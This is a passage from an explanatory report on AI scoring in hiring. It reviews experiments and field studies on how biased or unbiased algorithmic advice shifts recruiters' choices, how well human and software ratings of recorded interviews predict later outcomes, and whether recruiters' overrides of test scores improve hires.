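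This is a weak basis for a training programme. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons were. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so it is unclear why taking it would help. Someone who has just sorted faces by race may also guess what the résumé task is about and choose more carefully for the next few minutes. The study can't show whether the effect would last until a recruiter's next vacancy.

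### Professionals resisted the advice but still absorbed some bias

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar experiment with people who make such decisions for a living (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. These people then served as the job and loan applicants.

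The researchers then recruited 1,411 professionals in the two countries, about half from human resources and half from banking. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The HR professionals earned more if a person they had hired did more sums correctly.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI grades. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. Its reports showed this openly, for example with two pluses for being male or a minus for being Italian. The researchers also told participants that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

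The warning didn't make people less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had.

Even this small influence changed who benefited. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair AI didn't remove the nationality bias. These results combine hiring with lending, so the effect in hiring alone could be larger or smaller.

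Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups. Before choosing, they had said what kind of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. So the AI's bias added to the professionals' own, much as in the weighted average.

Gaudeul and colleagues then interviewed 13 of the participants. These participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own views of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software. They were least willing to rely on AI for judging "soft" qualities and doubted that it could rate interviews. The experiment's "interview score" came from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence, so it is somewhat similar to a personality score.

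The researchers conclude that employers should oversee the whole system instead of relying on individual reviewers. Their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends that employers let reviewers record their reasons for overrides, give them data on their own biases, and monitor who is hired. The researchers didn't test these measures, but the argument for them is strong. A recruiter who overrides a score to pick Omar over Leila can probably give a sensible reason. But if 35 of her 40 overrides this year helped men, someone should ask why, even if each override seemed reasonable on its own.

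### An AI score narrowed a gender gap

The evidence most favorable to the vendors' side comes from an experiment that used a real vacancy for a web developer in the United States. Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, had applicants type answers to five interview questions in a chat window. A commercial tool scored the answers for personality traits, work-related traits and communication skills, and gave each applicant an overall score out of 100.

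The researchers then paid 507 tech workers, most of whom had experience with hiring decisions, to each rate two men and two women. These evaluators read the typed answers and a short profile, and they knew their ratings would help decide who got the job. Some saw applicants' first names, some saw first names and the tool's overall score, and some saw neither.

Evaluators who saw only the names gave men 74.5 points on average and women 71.6. When the researchers hid the names, the gap was only 0.2 points, so the evaluators were probably reacting to gender rather than to weaker answers. When evaluators saw both the names and the AI scores, men led by 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

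The weighted average fits these results well. The AI scores were low, with an average of 31, and seeing them brought the evaluators' average rating down from 73 to 56. This is what would happen if evaluators gave the software a weight of about 0.4:

w = (73 − 56) / (73 − 31) ≈ 0.4

The tool scored women slightly higher than men, at 32 against 30. The expected gap is therefore 0.6 × 2.9 + 0.4 × (−2) ≈ 0.9 points, close to the 1.1 the researchers found. All these gaps are uncertain, so the match may be partly chance, but it suggests the score reduced the evaluators' bias without removing it. Evaluators were also more likely to rate a woman below her AI score than a man below his.

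Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci's claim that the score closed the gender gap is a bit too strong for the average rating. The two average gaps, 2.9 and 1.1, are not significantly different (p = 0.22), so the apparent improvement may be noise. The evidence is stronger near the top of the scale, where employers choose their shortlists. At the 90th percentile of ratings, the two gaps differed by 6.6 points (p = 0.02).

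The score also seemed to help most with the roughly 40% of evaluators who thought men were generally better at web development. Without AI scores, they rated women 5.6 points lower than men, and with the scores about 0.6 points lower. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so another study should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

This tool had no significant gender gap, but employers can't assume the same of every product. The researchers estimate that a tool would need a bias of about 25% against women before it left fewer of them among the top-rated applicants than using no AI, and even then only at the very top. That estimate assumes evaluators would trust a biased tool as much as this one, and it includes a benefit unrelated to review. When the researchers told applicants that AI would assess them, women became 18 percentage points more likely to complete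 the application and men 13 points less likely.

### Recruiters who could search for other candidates

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for suitable people and contact them about vacancies. Since 2023, software has first shown recruiters 100 recommended candidates for each job. They can check these recommendations before searching for more people, or skip them and search directly. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, dates of birth and gender.

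Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months. Kaya works at Jobindex. They compared women's chance of selection with men's:

parity ratio = share of available women selected / share of available men selected

If recruiters contact 1% of the men in the database and 0.8% of the women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

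| Candidates | Average parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Software's top picks | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.85 |
| – of these, found among the recommendations | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and software together are "more than the sum of its parts". On these figures, the most balanced group was the one recruiters found themselves after looking at the recommendations. Its ratio of 0.88 is higher than the ratio for either the software or the recruiters who ignored it, so it can't be a weighted average of the two. Either the recommendations changed how people searched, or the jobs were different.

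Differences between the jobs are probably a large part of the explanation. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the recommendations, often based on the industry and how hard the job looked. For the jobs where they did check, the software's top picks had a parity ratio of 0.710, compared with 0.699 for all jobs. This implies a ratio of roughly 0.68 for the jobs where they skipped the recommendations. The software made both sets of lists before the recruiters chose, so their choices can't have caused this 0.03 gap. The gap between the recruiters' own lists, 0.854 against 0.813, is only slightly bigger.

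A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. In jobs where recruiters checked the recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 among the software's top picks and 0.79 among the people recruiters contacted from the recommended list. The recruiters made the software's selection more balanced without seeing anyone's gender.

Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps subconsciously. This would be difficult with names and photos hidden, although a CV can contain other clues. They think the software could have learned its bias from the period before late 2021, when recruiters still saw names and photos. If so, today's recruiters may improve on the software simply because they judge without that information.

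An unequal ratio doesn't prove discrimination, because the main figures compare everyone in the database, whether or not they were qualified for the vacancy. If Jobindex has many vacancies for electricians, recruiters will contact more men. The average also hides differences between occupations. Recruiters contacted relatively few of the available women in childcare and relatively many in executive management. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired.

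### Why the results differ

| Study | Bias in the advice | Could reviewers tell gender or race? | Could they add candidates? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | None, moderate or severe | Yes | No | Online participants, invented vacancies |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Towards men and Germans, or none | Yes | No | Professionals, simulated hiring and lending |
| Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci | No significant gender gap | Yes, if they saw names | No | Tech workers, real vacancy |
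| Kaya and Bogers | Towards men | Jobindex hid gender | Yes | Recruiters, real vacancies |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in the software's advice. In the three experiments, people's choices shifted towards that advice. This made their choices less fair when the software was biased and they weren't, and fairer when they were biased and the software wasn't. The web-developer experiment therefore doesn't contradict the résumé experiment. Evaluators in the first saw scores with almost no gender gap, while participants in the second saw recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased.

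The experiments differ more in how much the advice changed people's choices. The résumé participants had equally good candidates, little time and nothing at stake, so they relied almost entirely on the advice. The European professionals had just written down what they were looking for and were choosing between people who differed in age, education and income, which probably encouraged them to rely on their own judgement. An employer can't assume that its recruiters will behave like either group.

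Whether reviewers can add candidates may also matter. Participants in the résumé study had to choose from five people, so they couldn't look elsewhere if the recommendations seemed lopsided, whereas a Jobindex recruiter could search the whole database. The equivalent in video recruitment would be opening the recordings of people the software ranked low, provided no threshold has removed them.

The Jobindex study has the most realistic setting but the weakest evidence about cause and effect, because the recruiters chose when to use the recommendations. The experiments assigned people at random, which gives stronger evidence about cause, but two of them used hypothetical decisions. People might take more care over a real applicant, but they might also take less care after the hundredth application of the week, and experiments with four lists or 12 pairs are too short to test this.

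### What could carry over to video

A moderate bias should also be hard to spot in video, because the difficulty doesn't depend on the medium. Suppose the software scores women 3 points lower than equally good men on a 100-point scale. A recruiter who watches Leila's recording can't tell whether she deserved 62 or 65. Even if the recruiter watched 20 more recordings and agreed with every score to within a few points, the scores could still contain that bias.

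It is less clear how much weight recruiters would give a personality score. The web-developer experiment comes closest because its tool scored interview answers partly for personality, but the evaluators saw only one overall number and read the answers as text. The professionals in Italy and Germany distrusted AI to judge soft qualities, so they might largely ignore a score for agreeableness. Other recruiters might follow such a score because they have little evidence against it.

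The results that depended on hiding gender probably won't carry over to video interviews. A recruiter who watches a video can usually guess the applicant's gender and rough age, and often their ethnicity. At Jobindex she would have known none of this for certain. An employer could have recruiters read transcripts without names before they watch anything, and the web-developer experiment suggests that this might help. But they would be working from the same text as the software, including any mistakes in it.

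A recording also gives recruiters more to react to than a name on a résumé. This could increase prejudice, or the applicant's answers could outweigh it. None of the four studies shows which effect is stronger.

Accents are a particular concern because they can bias both the software and the recruiter against the same candidate. A garbled transcript may lower Leila's score, and a recruiter who finds her accent tiring may agree with the low score. Both biases then lower her weighted average, and no value of w removes the disadvantage.

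But a recruiter who listens carefully could also catch the bad transcript and judge what Leila actually said. This may be the strongest argument for human review of video, but the four studies couldn't test it because their reviewers had no recording to compare with the text.

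## Whether recruiters judge recorded interviews better than the software

A recruiter who plays Leila's recording hears warmth, hesitation and tone, which aren't available to software that scores only the transcript. The recruiter's overrides are useful only if what she notices helps predict how Leila would do in the job and isn't already reflected in the score. Avery and colleagues ran the most direct test of this so far, but on competency scores rather than personality scores.

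### A thousand interviews, scored twice

From April 2024, the researchers advertised three real technology jobs in the United States, for a programmer, a web designer and a content creator. They invited 2,535 applicants to record an interview, and about 40% did, which left 1,019 interviews for the main comparison. Each applicant answered five questions, such as how they had coped when they felt overwhelmed, and had up to two minutes per answer. Some recorded video and others recorded only their voice.

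The vendor's software scored the transcripts for communication and for competencies such as adaptability, dependability and composure. Dependability is close to conscientiousness, and composure is close to emotional stability, so the results may be relevant to personality scores too, although competencies are narrower than traits.

A recruitment firm supplied four experienced evaluators, who watched or listened to the recordings and rated applicants on the same scales as the software. They didn't know that software was also scoring the interviews or that they were part of an experiment. Most applicants had only one evaluator, but all four rated a random sample of 100.

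In that sample, the correlation between evaluators was 0.66. This is good agreement, and well above the reliabilities of 0.32 to 0.46 for the recruiters in Zhang and colleagues' study. The correlation between the evaluators' scores and the software's was lower, at 0.43. Some of that disagreement is noise in the evaluators' ratings, which a standard correction can remove:

0.43 / √0.66 ≈ 0.53

Even the average rating from a very large panel of similar evaluators would correlate at only about 0.53 with the software's scores. The evaluators' ratings consistently reflected something that the software's scores didn't, or the reverse.

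### Who would have made the shortlist

The disagreement would have changed which applicants advanced. This table compares everyone interviewed with the applicants each method scored highest. "Minority applicants" here are mainly Black and Hispanic. Avery and colleagues grouped Asian applicants with white applicants because neither group is underrepresented in the technology industry.

| | Everyone interviewed | Evaluators' top 25% | Software's top 25% | Software's top 10% |
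|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% | 42% |
| Minority applicants | 32% | 30% | 37% | 42% |

The evaluators' top 10% is missing because they gave so many applicants the same score that the cut-offs for the top 10% and top 25% were identical. About a quarter of all applicants reached that score. Avery and colleagues' "top 10%" comparison is therefore between about 100 people chosen by the software and about 250 chosen by the evaluators. The top 25% lists are a fairer comparison, and the gap there is still 15 percentage points for men.

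The software's list has a higher share of women and minority applicants than the applicant pool, and the evaluators' list is closer to the pool. This doesn't show which is fairer, because the evaluators may have undervalued women's answers, or the software may reward a way of talking that is more common among women. Avery and colleagues found no sign that either score predicted later success better for one gender or racial group than for another. This is mildly reassuring, but the software could still be adding the same small bonus to every woman's score.

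The interview format also affected which applicants were scored. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview. In a comparison group that only had to confirm interest in the job, 85% of applicants continued, and men and women were equally likely to do so. An employer that adopts both the interview and the software therefore loses some women before the software favours those who remain.

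### What the scores predicted a year later

About a year after the applications, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. They checked who had a new job or role, who had gone from unemployed to employed, and who had a senior job title. The table shows how many percentage points more likely each outcome was when a score was one standard deviation higher.

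| Outcome | Software's score alone | Evaluators' score alone | Evaluators' score, with the software's taken into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| Employed (if previously unemployed) | +7.9 | +1.2 | −2.0 |
| Senior job title | +6.1 | −1.2 | −4.0 |

About 44% of applicants had found a new job or role. For someone whose software score was one standard deviation above average, the chance was about 51%. The evaluators' scores also somewhat predicted who had found one, but they added almost nothing once the software's score was known.

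Neither score predicted well who found a new job. The software's score explained 2.0% of the differences in that outcome (a correlation of about 0.14), and the evaluators' score explained 0.6% (about 0.08). Both scores together still explained only 2.0%.

The software's lead is also less certain than the paper's summary suggests. With both scores in the model, the difference between them was only borderline significant for new jobs and employment, the two outcomes the researchers had planned to study. The difference was clear for seniority, but the researchers added that outcome later, and an applicant who was already a manager when she applied could count as a success. After they accounted for experience and education, the software's own link with seniority was also borderline significant.

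The evaluators' contribution of 0.9 points for new jobs is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +5 points, so the evaluators may have added something useful that the study was too small to detect.

The applicants' CVs did add useful information. Another commercial tool had scored them against the job description. After accounting for both interview scores, applicants whose CV score was one standard deviation higher were still 5.1 percentage points more likely to get a new job. The CV score therefore added more than a second opinion on the same interview did. This suggests that a recruiter who reads about Leila's years of shop work may contribute more than one who only watches her video. However, software scored these CVs, so the result doesn't show that recruiters would use them equally well.

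### Whether a new job is a good test

The study has a great advantage over an employer's own records because Avery and colleagues could follow applicants whom the software or the evaluators would have rejected.

However, they didn't measure how well anyone worked. A new job mostly reflects another employer's decision, and that employer probably held an interview too, so a score that predicts new jobs may be picking out people who interview well. The results could even be partly circular, because most Fortune 100 companies use this software, and it may have scored some of the same applicants when they applied elsewhere. Readers can't tell from the paper how often this happened.

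The evaluators may also have been at a disadvantage. They worked for an outside firm at a fixed wage and had no stake in who got the job. The paper gives their working hours in IST, probably Indian Standard Time, so they may have been in India while judging American applicants. A retailer's own recruiter would know more about what its shops need.

Random error in a single evaluator's rating doesn't explain the gap, however. If all four evaluators had rated everyone, the correlation between their average rating and new jobs would have been only about 0.09, up from 0.08 and still well short of the software's 0.14.

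The evaluators never saw the software's scores, so they could not override them. A recruiter who sees a 2 for adaptability and replays that answer to check it might find a specific mistake that the evaluators had no reason to look for, or seeing the 2 might move her own rating closer to it.

### How the evaluators lost information

Avery and colleagues found three patterns in the evaluators' ratings that may explain why they predicted so little.

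The evaluators' scores varied with the time of day. Each evaluator scored about 250 interviews over 15 days, in random order. Scores started low in the late morning, rose around midday, levelled off in the afternoon and rose again in the evening. An applicant could therefore gain or lose points because of when an evaluator scored her interview. The evaluators' scores also became less useful for predicting new jobs as the day went on. The software's scores stayed flat, but this was bound to happen because the researchers plotted them against the time when a person had rated the same interview. The flat line is mainly evidence that the better applicants weren't concentrated at particular hours.

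Evaluators also gave an applicant much the same score for every answer. Their scores for the first answer correlated with their scores for each later answer at above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the software. Avery and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, in which the first score pulls later ones towards it.

A general impression of the applicant seems at least as likely as the first answer to explain why the later scores were correlated. If the first answer were the only thing connecting the later scores, the correlations between those scores should be roughly 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, but they were above 0.83. The evaluators may have liked or disliked an applicant's manner throughout the interview. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by shuffling the order of the questions.

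Either way, the evaluators got little out of the last four answers. If k ratings are equally good and have a correlation of r with one another, averaging them multiplies the validity of a single rating by:

√(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

With five answers, this is about 1.09 when r is 0.8 and 1.29 when r is 0.5. So the evaluators' predictions should be about 9% better from five answers than from one, and the software's about 29% better. The results roughly fit this. Each extra answer improved the software's predictions of who would find a new job, while the evaluators' predictions hardly improved after the first.

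This could easily mislead a recruiter who is checking Leila's adaptability score. If Leila stumbles over the first question, the recruiter may also mark down her story about the market stall, then take that low rating as confirmation of the software's score of 2.

The third pattern was compression. Nearly half of the evaluators' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5, and many applicants were bunched at a few values, while the software spread its scores more smoothly. A narrow range is harmless if the order is right, but ties are a problem because an employer with ten places can't use the scores to choose between 30 people who all got a 4. Some of the bunching probably also comes from the general impression, since an evaluator who gives a 4 for every answer produces an average of exactly 4. Evaluators who used more of the scale seemed to predict better, but with only four evaluators this is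 very weak evidence.

### Applicants who exaggerate

Recruiters may be better than software at noticing when an applicant exaggerates. In *From Opacity to Transparency* (2026), Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three co-authors report eight studies of recorded interviews. Applicants who expected software to evaluate them felt more stressed and exaggerated more than those who expected a person to.

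The software scored applicants who exaggerated as highly as those who honestly described the same qualifications, according to the university's account of the research, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026). Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. This evidence is closer to personality scoring than the Monash University experiment by Avery and colleagues, because one group of applicants learned that the software would rate their personality, work style, teamwork and job-related abilities.

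But evaluators who could see the software's scores moved their own ratings towards them and relied less on their own judgement, so they lost some of the advantage that would have justified an override.

That advantage may also be modest. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* describes people's accuracy at detecting deceptive self-presentation as limited. Evaluators can give exaggerators lower scores on average and still misjudge many individuals, including honest applicants who sound boastful. Software may not even encourage exaggeration, since Langer, König and Hemsing (2020), in *Is anybody listening?*, found less deceptive behaviour when applicants expected automatic evaluation.

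Employers may be able to reduce exaggeration by applicants before a recruiter gets involved. When Lakhiwal and his co-authors told applicants what the software looked for and what it would rate, exaggeration fell to about the level they saw with human evaluators.

These findings also show a weakness in using applicants' new jobs to compare recruiters with software. An applicant who exaggerates well may impress the next employer too. She would then count as a success in the LinkedIn data, and an evaluator who had noticed the exaggeration would appear to be wrong.

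### Combining information by formula or by judgement

A recruiter who notices an exaggeration still has to decide how much weight to give it alongside everything else she knows about the applicant. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades and found that people do it worse than simple formulas.

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 17 studies comparing how well experts and formulas predicted people's performance at work or in education. The experts looked at information such as test results, interview ratings and work history. The formula, sometimes just an average, used the same information or less.

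The formulas' predictions of job performance had an average correlation of 0.44 with the results, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had fitted them to the same people whose results they were predicting. The strictest correction for this lowers the formulas' figure to 0.40, which is still a large lead. For promotion and other career advancement, the same correction removes the formulas' lead and leaves both at 0.36.

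The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and many had more information than the formula. Their main problem seems to have been inconsistency. An expert might give work history a lot of weight for one candidate and hardly any for another. This would help if the expert could tell when work history mattered more, but it usually doesn't help. Kuncel and colleagues cite research in which a formula based on an expert's own average weights predicted better than the expert did, because it applied those weights consistently to everyone. The experts' additional knowledge typically had little or no predictive value.

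Other reviews reach similar conclusions, though not always as strongly. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour, but substantially better in fewer than half of those studies. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) concluded that formulas match or beat overall judgement in selecting staff and students, and noted that practitioners rarely use them.

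This research doesn't show that software interprets an interview better than a person does. Many of the formulas included ratings people made after an interview or a practical exercise, and Kuncel and colleagues think experts are good at collecting such information. The formulas also drew on well-established tests. A formula would have much less useful information if it relied on an emotional stability score that changes from one week to the next.

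### How much a recruiter's rating should count

An employer could follow this advice by having a recruiter rate the recording and adding her rating to a formula alongside the software's score. The best weights depend on three correlations. Let s be the software's validity (here, the correlation between its score and job performance), h the recruiter's validity, and c the correlation between the two scores. With both scores in standard deviations from the average, the best weights are:

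software's weight = (s − h × c) / (1 − c²)

recruiter's weight = (h − s × c) / (1 − c²)

Suppose s is 0.30 and h is 0.15. Both figures are assumptions, but the software's lead is about the same in proportion as it was for new jobs. For c, take the 0.43 that Avery and colleagues found:

software's weight = (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.43) / (1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.29

recruiter's weight = (0.15 − 0.30 × 0.43) / (1 − 0.43²) ≈ 0.03

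The recruiter's rating is half as valid as the software's score but should get only about a tenth of the score's weight, because the score already includes most of what the rating predicts. If the rating's validity were 0.25, the weights would be about 0.24 for the score and 0.15 for the rating.

Her rating improves the prediction only if h is greater than s × c, which is 0.13 in this example. In the experiment, the evaluators' correlation for new jobs was about 0.08, just above the equivalent minimum of 0.14 × 0.43 ≈ 0.06.

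Employers rarely calculate the best weights, so the results of simpler rules also matter. This table shows the validity of the final rating.

| How the employer uses the two ratings | Recruiter's validity 0.15 | Recruiter's validity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Software's score alone | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both, with the best weights | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Both, counted equally | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Recruiter's rating replaces the score | 0.15 | 0.25 |

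Adding the better recruiter's rating to the software's score raises the chance that the higher-rated of two applicants is the better worker from about 60% to 61%, if scores and performance follow bell curves. Adding the weaker recruiter's rating doesn't improve predictions even with the best weights, and makes them worse when it counts as much as the software's score. With equal weights, a recruiter's rating would need a validity of at least 0.21 to improve on the software alone.

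Replacing every software score with the recruiter's rating makes the predictions worse in both cases, even though the better recruiter's ratings contain information that the software's scores don't. If she rates Leila's answer a 4 and the software gives it a 2, her rating is a reason to raise the score, but usually not all the way to 4.

The software's validity could be much lower than 0.30 for personality scores. If it were only 0.10 and the recruiter's were still 0.15, the best weights would be about 0.04 for the software and 0.13 for the recruiter. The recruiter's judgment should then count about three times as much as the score. An employer that has never checked its personality scores against its employees' performance can't tell which case applies.

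The similarity of the two ratings also matters. If the recruiter and the software both mark Leila down for using short words and saying "OK" a lot, c will be high and the recruiter will find it harder to add anything. With s at 0.30 and c at 0.8, the recruiter's rating would need a validity above 0.24 to help at all.

These weights are averages across all applicants, so they can hide a few cases where the recruiter should overrule the software. If the transcript has "hated" where Leila said "aided", the recruiter's rating of the real answer is much better evidence than the score. The same is true when the sound cuts out, or when a manager has worked with an internal candidate for years. A recruiter who goes against the score because Leila seemed warm or nervous has much weaker grounds. She may be right about Leila, but in the research that Kuncel and colleagues reviewed, such adjustments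 usually made predictions worse.

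## What happens to hiring when people overrule or use the scores

Research on combining information mostly compares predictions. Measuring how overrides affect an employer's staff requires records of what the score recommended, whom the recruiter hired instead and how that person did in the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) uses such records from a company that sells job tests. It provides the best available evidence on real overrides, although the scores came from an online questionnaire rather than video.

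In two newer studies, an AI system interviewed applicants and people still decided whom to hire. The studies show how useful the information from the interviews was, but not whether recruiters were right to go against a score.

### A test with three colours

The 15 firms in Hoffman, Kahn and Li's data all hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers couldn't name it, but they compare it to data entry, grading standardised tests and call-centre work. Half of the workers who left did so within 99 days, even though every firm paid for training that lasted from a week to a couple of months.

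The test took 30 to 60 minutes and asked about personality, technical and cognitive skills, and what the applicant would do in various situations at work. The vendor's algorithm looked for answers that had predicted how long earlier employees stayed and, at some firms, how much they produced. It rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

Recruiters saw the colour, which represented a suitability score based partly on personality questions, but not the personality results themselves. The firms encouraged them to consider the colour and mostly let them hire whom they liked, although some had policies against hiring low scorers.

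The firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it, adjusting for lasting differences between sites and for when each person started. People hired with the test stayed about 26% longer. The share who stayed at least six months rose by 6 percentage points, and the share who stayed at least a year rose by 7.5. These firms chose to buy the test, perhaps because they expected it to work well for them, so other employers might gain less.

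### How to count exceptions

Hoffman and colleagues call it an exception when a recruiter hires a yellow applicant while a green one goes without a job, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. They count every such pair and divide by the largest number the recruiter could have produced with the same applicants and vacancies:

exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens + yellows not hired)] / maximum possible

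Suppose Leila applies to one of these firms and gets a yellow. The other nine applicants are five greens, two yellows and two reds, and the recruiter has three jobs to fill. The recruiter hires Leila and two greens. Leila was hired over the three remaining greens, which counts as 1 × 3 = 3 exceptions. Hiring both reds and one yellow would have produced the most exceptions, 1 × 5 + 2 × (5 + 2) = 19. The recruiter's exception rate is 3/19, or 16%.

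| Whom the recruiter hires | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three greens | 0 | 0% |
| Two greens and Leila | 1 × 3 = 3 | 16% |
| Two greens and a red | 1 × (3 + 3) = 6 | 32% |
| One green, Leila and a red | 1 × 4 + 1 × (4 + 2) = 10 | 53% |
| Leila and both reds | 1 × 5 + 2 × (5 + 2) = 19 | 100% |

A recruiter who drew three names out of a hat would average 38% here.

The exception rate is the number of exceptions divided by the maximum possible number, which makes pools of different sizes comparable. Real pools had 260 applicants on average, so hiring a single yellow could easily count as a hundred exceptions. The rate therefore differs from the share of hires that went against the test. In the second row, that share is one in three, because of Leila, but the exception rate is 16%.

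The average exception rate across almost 3,700 pools was 22%. About 86% of the people hired came from pools with fewer exceptions than random hiring would have produced. Recruiters clearly paid attention to the colours but often departed from them.

### Recruiters who made more exceptions

The 445 recruiters varied in how often they made exceptions. When a recruiter's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), the people she hired left about 6% sooner, or about six days sooner on a typical stay of 99 days. People hired by recruiters at the 10th percentile for exceptions stayed about 15% longer than those hired by recruiters at the 90th.

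Sites with many exceptions also gained less from the test. At a site with an average exception rate, the test lengthened stays by about 26%. The researchers estimate that the gain was about 10% at a site with a rate one standard deviation above average and about 46% at a site one standard deviation below. This comparison is less convincing because sites differ in many ways, and a site with careless recruiters may also have bad managers who drive people out.

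### Did they have good reasons?

A recruiter who has interviewed Leila may have learned something the test didn't measure, in which case the employer should want an exception. But a recruiter may also make exceptions because she likes people who remind her of herself, and the hiring records would look the same in both cases.

Hoffman and colleagues deal with this using a simple model, in which a recruiter values an applicant at:

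U = (1 − k) × a + k × b

Here *a* is what the applicant is worth to the employer, and *b* is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, including a false impression of talent. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to *b*. She can see *b* directly but can only roughly estimate *a* from the interview and the résumé.

Recruiters make more exceptions when they have better information about a and when k is higher, but only better information about a improves their hires. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If better information explained most of the differences between recruiters, those hires would have stayed longer, so bias or mistakes probably explain a good part of the differences.

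Even the recruiters with low exception rates made some exceptions, and those may have helped. The study compares recruiters with one another, and none of them always hired greens first, so it can't show that doing so would have worked better.

The pattern could also have more innocent explanations. Some recruiters may have had unusually weak greens to choose from, or worked at sites where few people stayed long. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared recruiters at the same site, and adjusted for local unemployment and for the number and colours of the applicants. Each recruiter's rate was also averaged over many pools (18 for the typical recruiter), so one bad month wouldn't have changed it much.

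Job offers are a harder problem because the data didn't include them. If all five greens in Leila's pool had turned the job down, hiring her would look like an exception even though the recruiter had followed the test. The researchers repeated the analysis using only pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this should happen less often, and the result held. Greens could still have turned down offers in those pools, so this check only reduces the problem.

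The most direct check uses people whom recruiters passed over and then hired in a later month. If the exceptions were good decisions, the yellow whom the recruiter hired first should have outlasted the green who had to wait. This didn't happen:

| Recruiter first hired | Recruiter passed over, then hired later | How much longer the passed-over person stayed |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow | A green | 4% (could be chance) |
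| A red | A green | 14% |
| A red | A yellow | 12% |

The difference between the rows matters for someone like Leila, because the evidence against picking a middle-tier applicant over a top-tier one is weak. Only the exceptions for reds clearly turned out worse. The comparison may also make the recruiters' exceptions look worse than they were, because it includes only the passed-over applicants they later hired. The greens they never hired might have left sooner.

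### Why staying longer isn't the same as working well

Length of employment was a sensible measure for these firms because they had it for everyone and lost money whenever someone left soon after training. But it probably favours the test, which the vendor had designed largely to predict who would stay. Recruiters may have been looking for something else, such as accuracy or patience with angry callers. The measure also counts an excellent worker who leaves after two months for a better job as a bad hire.

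Hoffman and colleagues also had the number of tasks completed per hour for about a quarter of the workers, which averaged 8.4. Greens weren't significantly faster than reds, and introducing the test had no clear effect on speed. So using the test seems to have brought in people who stayed, but there is little sign that it brought in faster workers.

Recruiters who made more exceptions didn't hire faster workers either. Their hires completed 0.11 fewer tasks per hour for each standard deviation increase in the exception rate (standard error 0.095), so the true effect could be zero. The data rule out a gain of more than about 1%. It therefore seems unlikely that recruiters were knowingly giving up loyalty for speed, though they could have been getting better accuracy or teamwork, which the study didn't measure.

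Hoffman discussed these results again in *The Hiring Revolution* (2026), an interview with the economic consulting firm Analysis Group. He called tenure "one proxy" for quality and said that overrides "may not always add value". He also said the pattern varied between managers and depended on how employers design and monitor the process. In his view, employers should keep people involved but actively guide their judgement. This is a fair summary of the evidence on overrides, but he was less careful when he said that such tools can help firms find more productive workers, because the test had no clear effect on output in his own data.

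How much of this applies to video interviews depends on the job and on what the score predicts. Overruling a test that predicts who will stay tends to produce hires who leave sooner, but ignoring a vendor's emotional stability score does no harm if the score predicts nothing. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' private information to be more useful in skilled work with complex tasks. The recruiters in their study generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to notice their own mistakes.

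### Recruiters who could see an AI interview report

In the two experiments by Aka and colleagues, micro1's AI interviewer questioned applicants for junior technical jobs and rated each of their skills on a four-point scale from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". These ratings are closer to competency scores than to personality scores.

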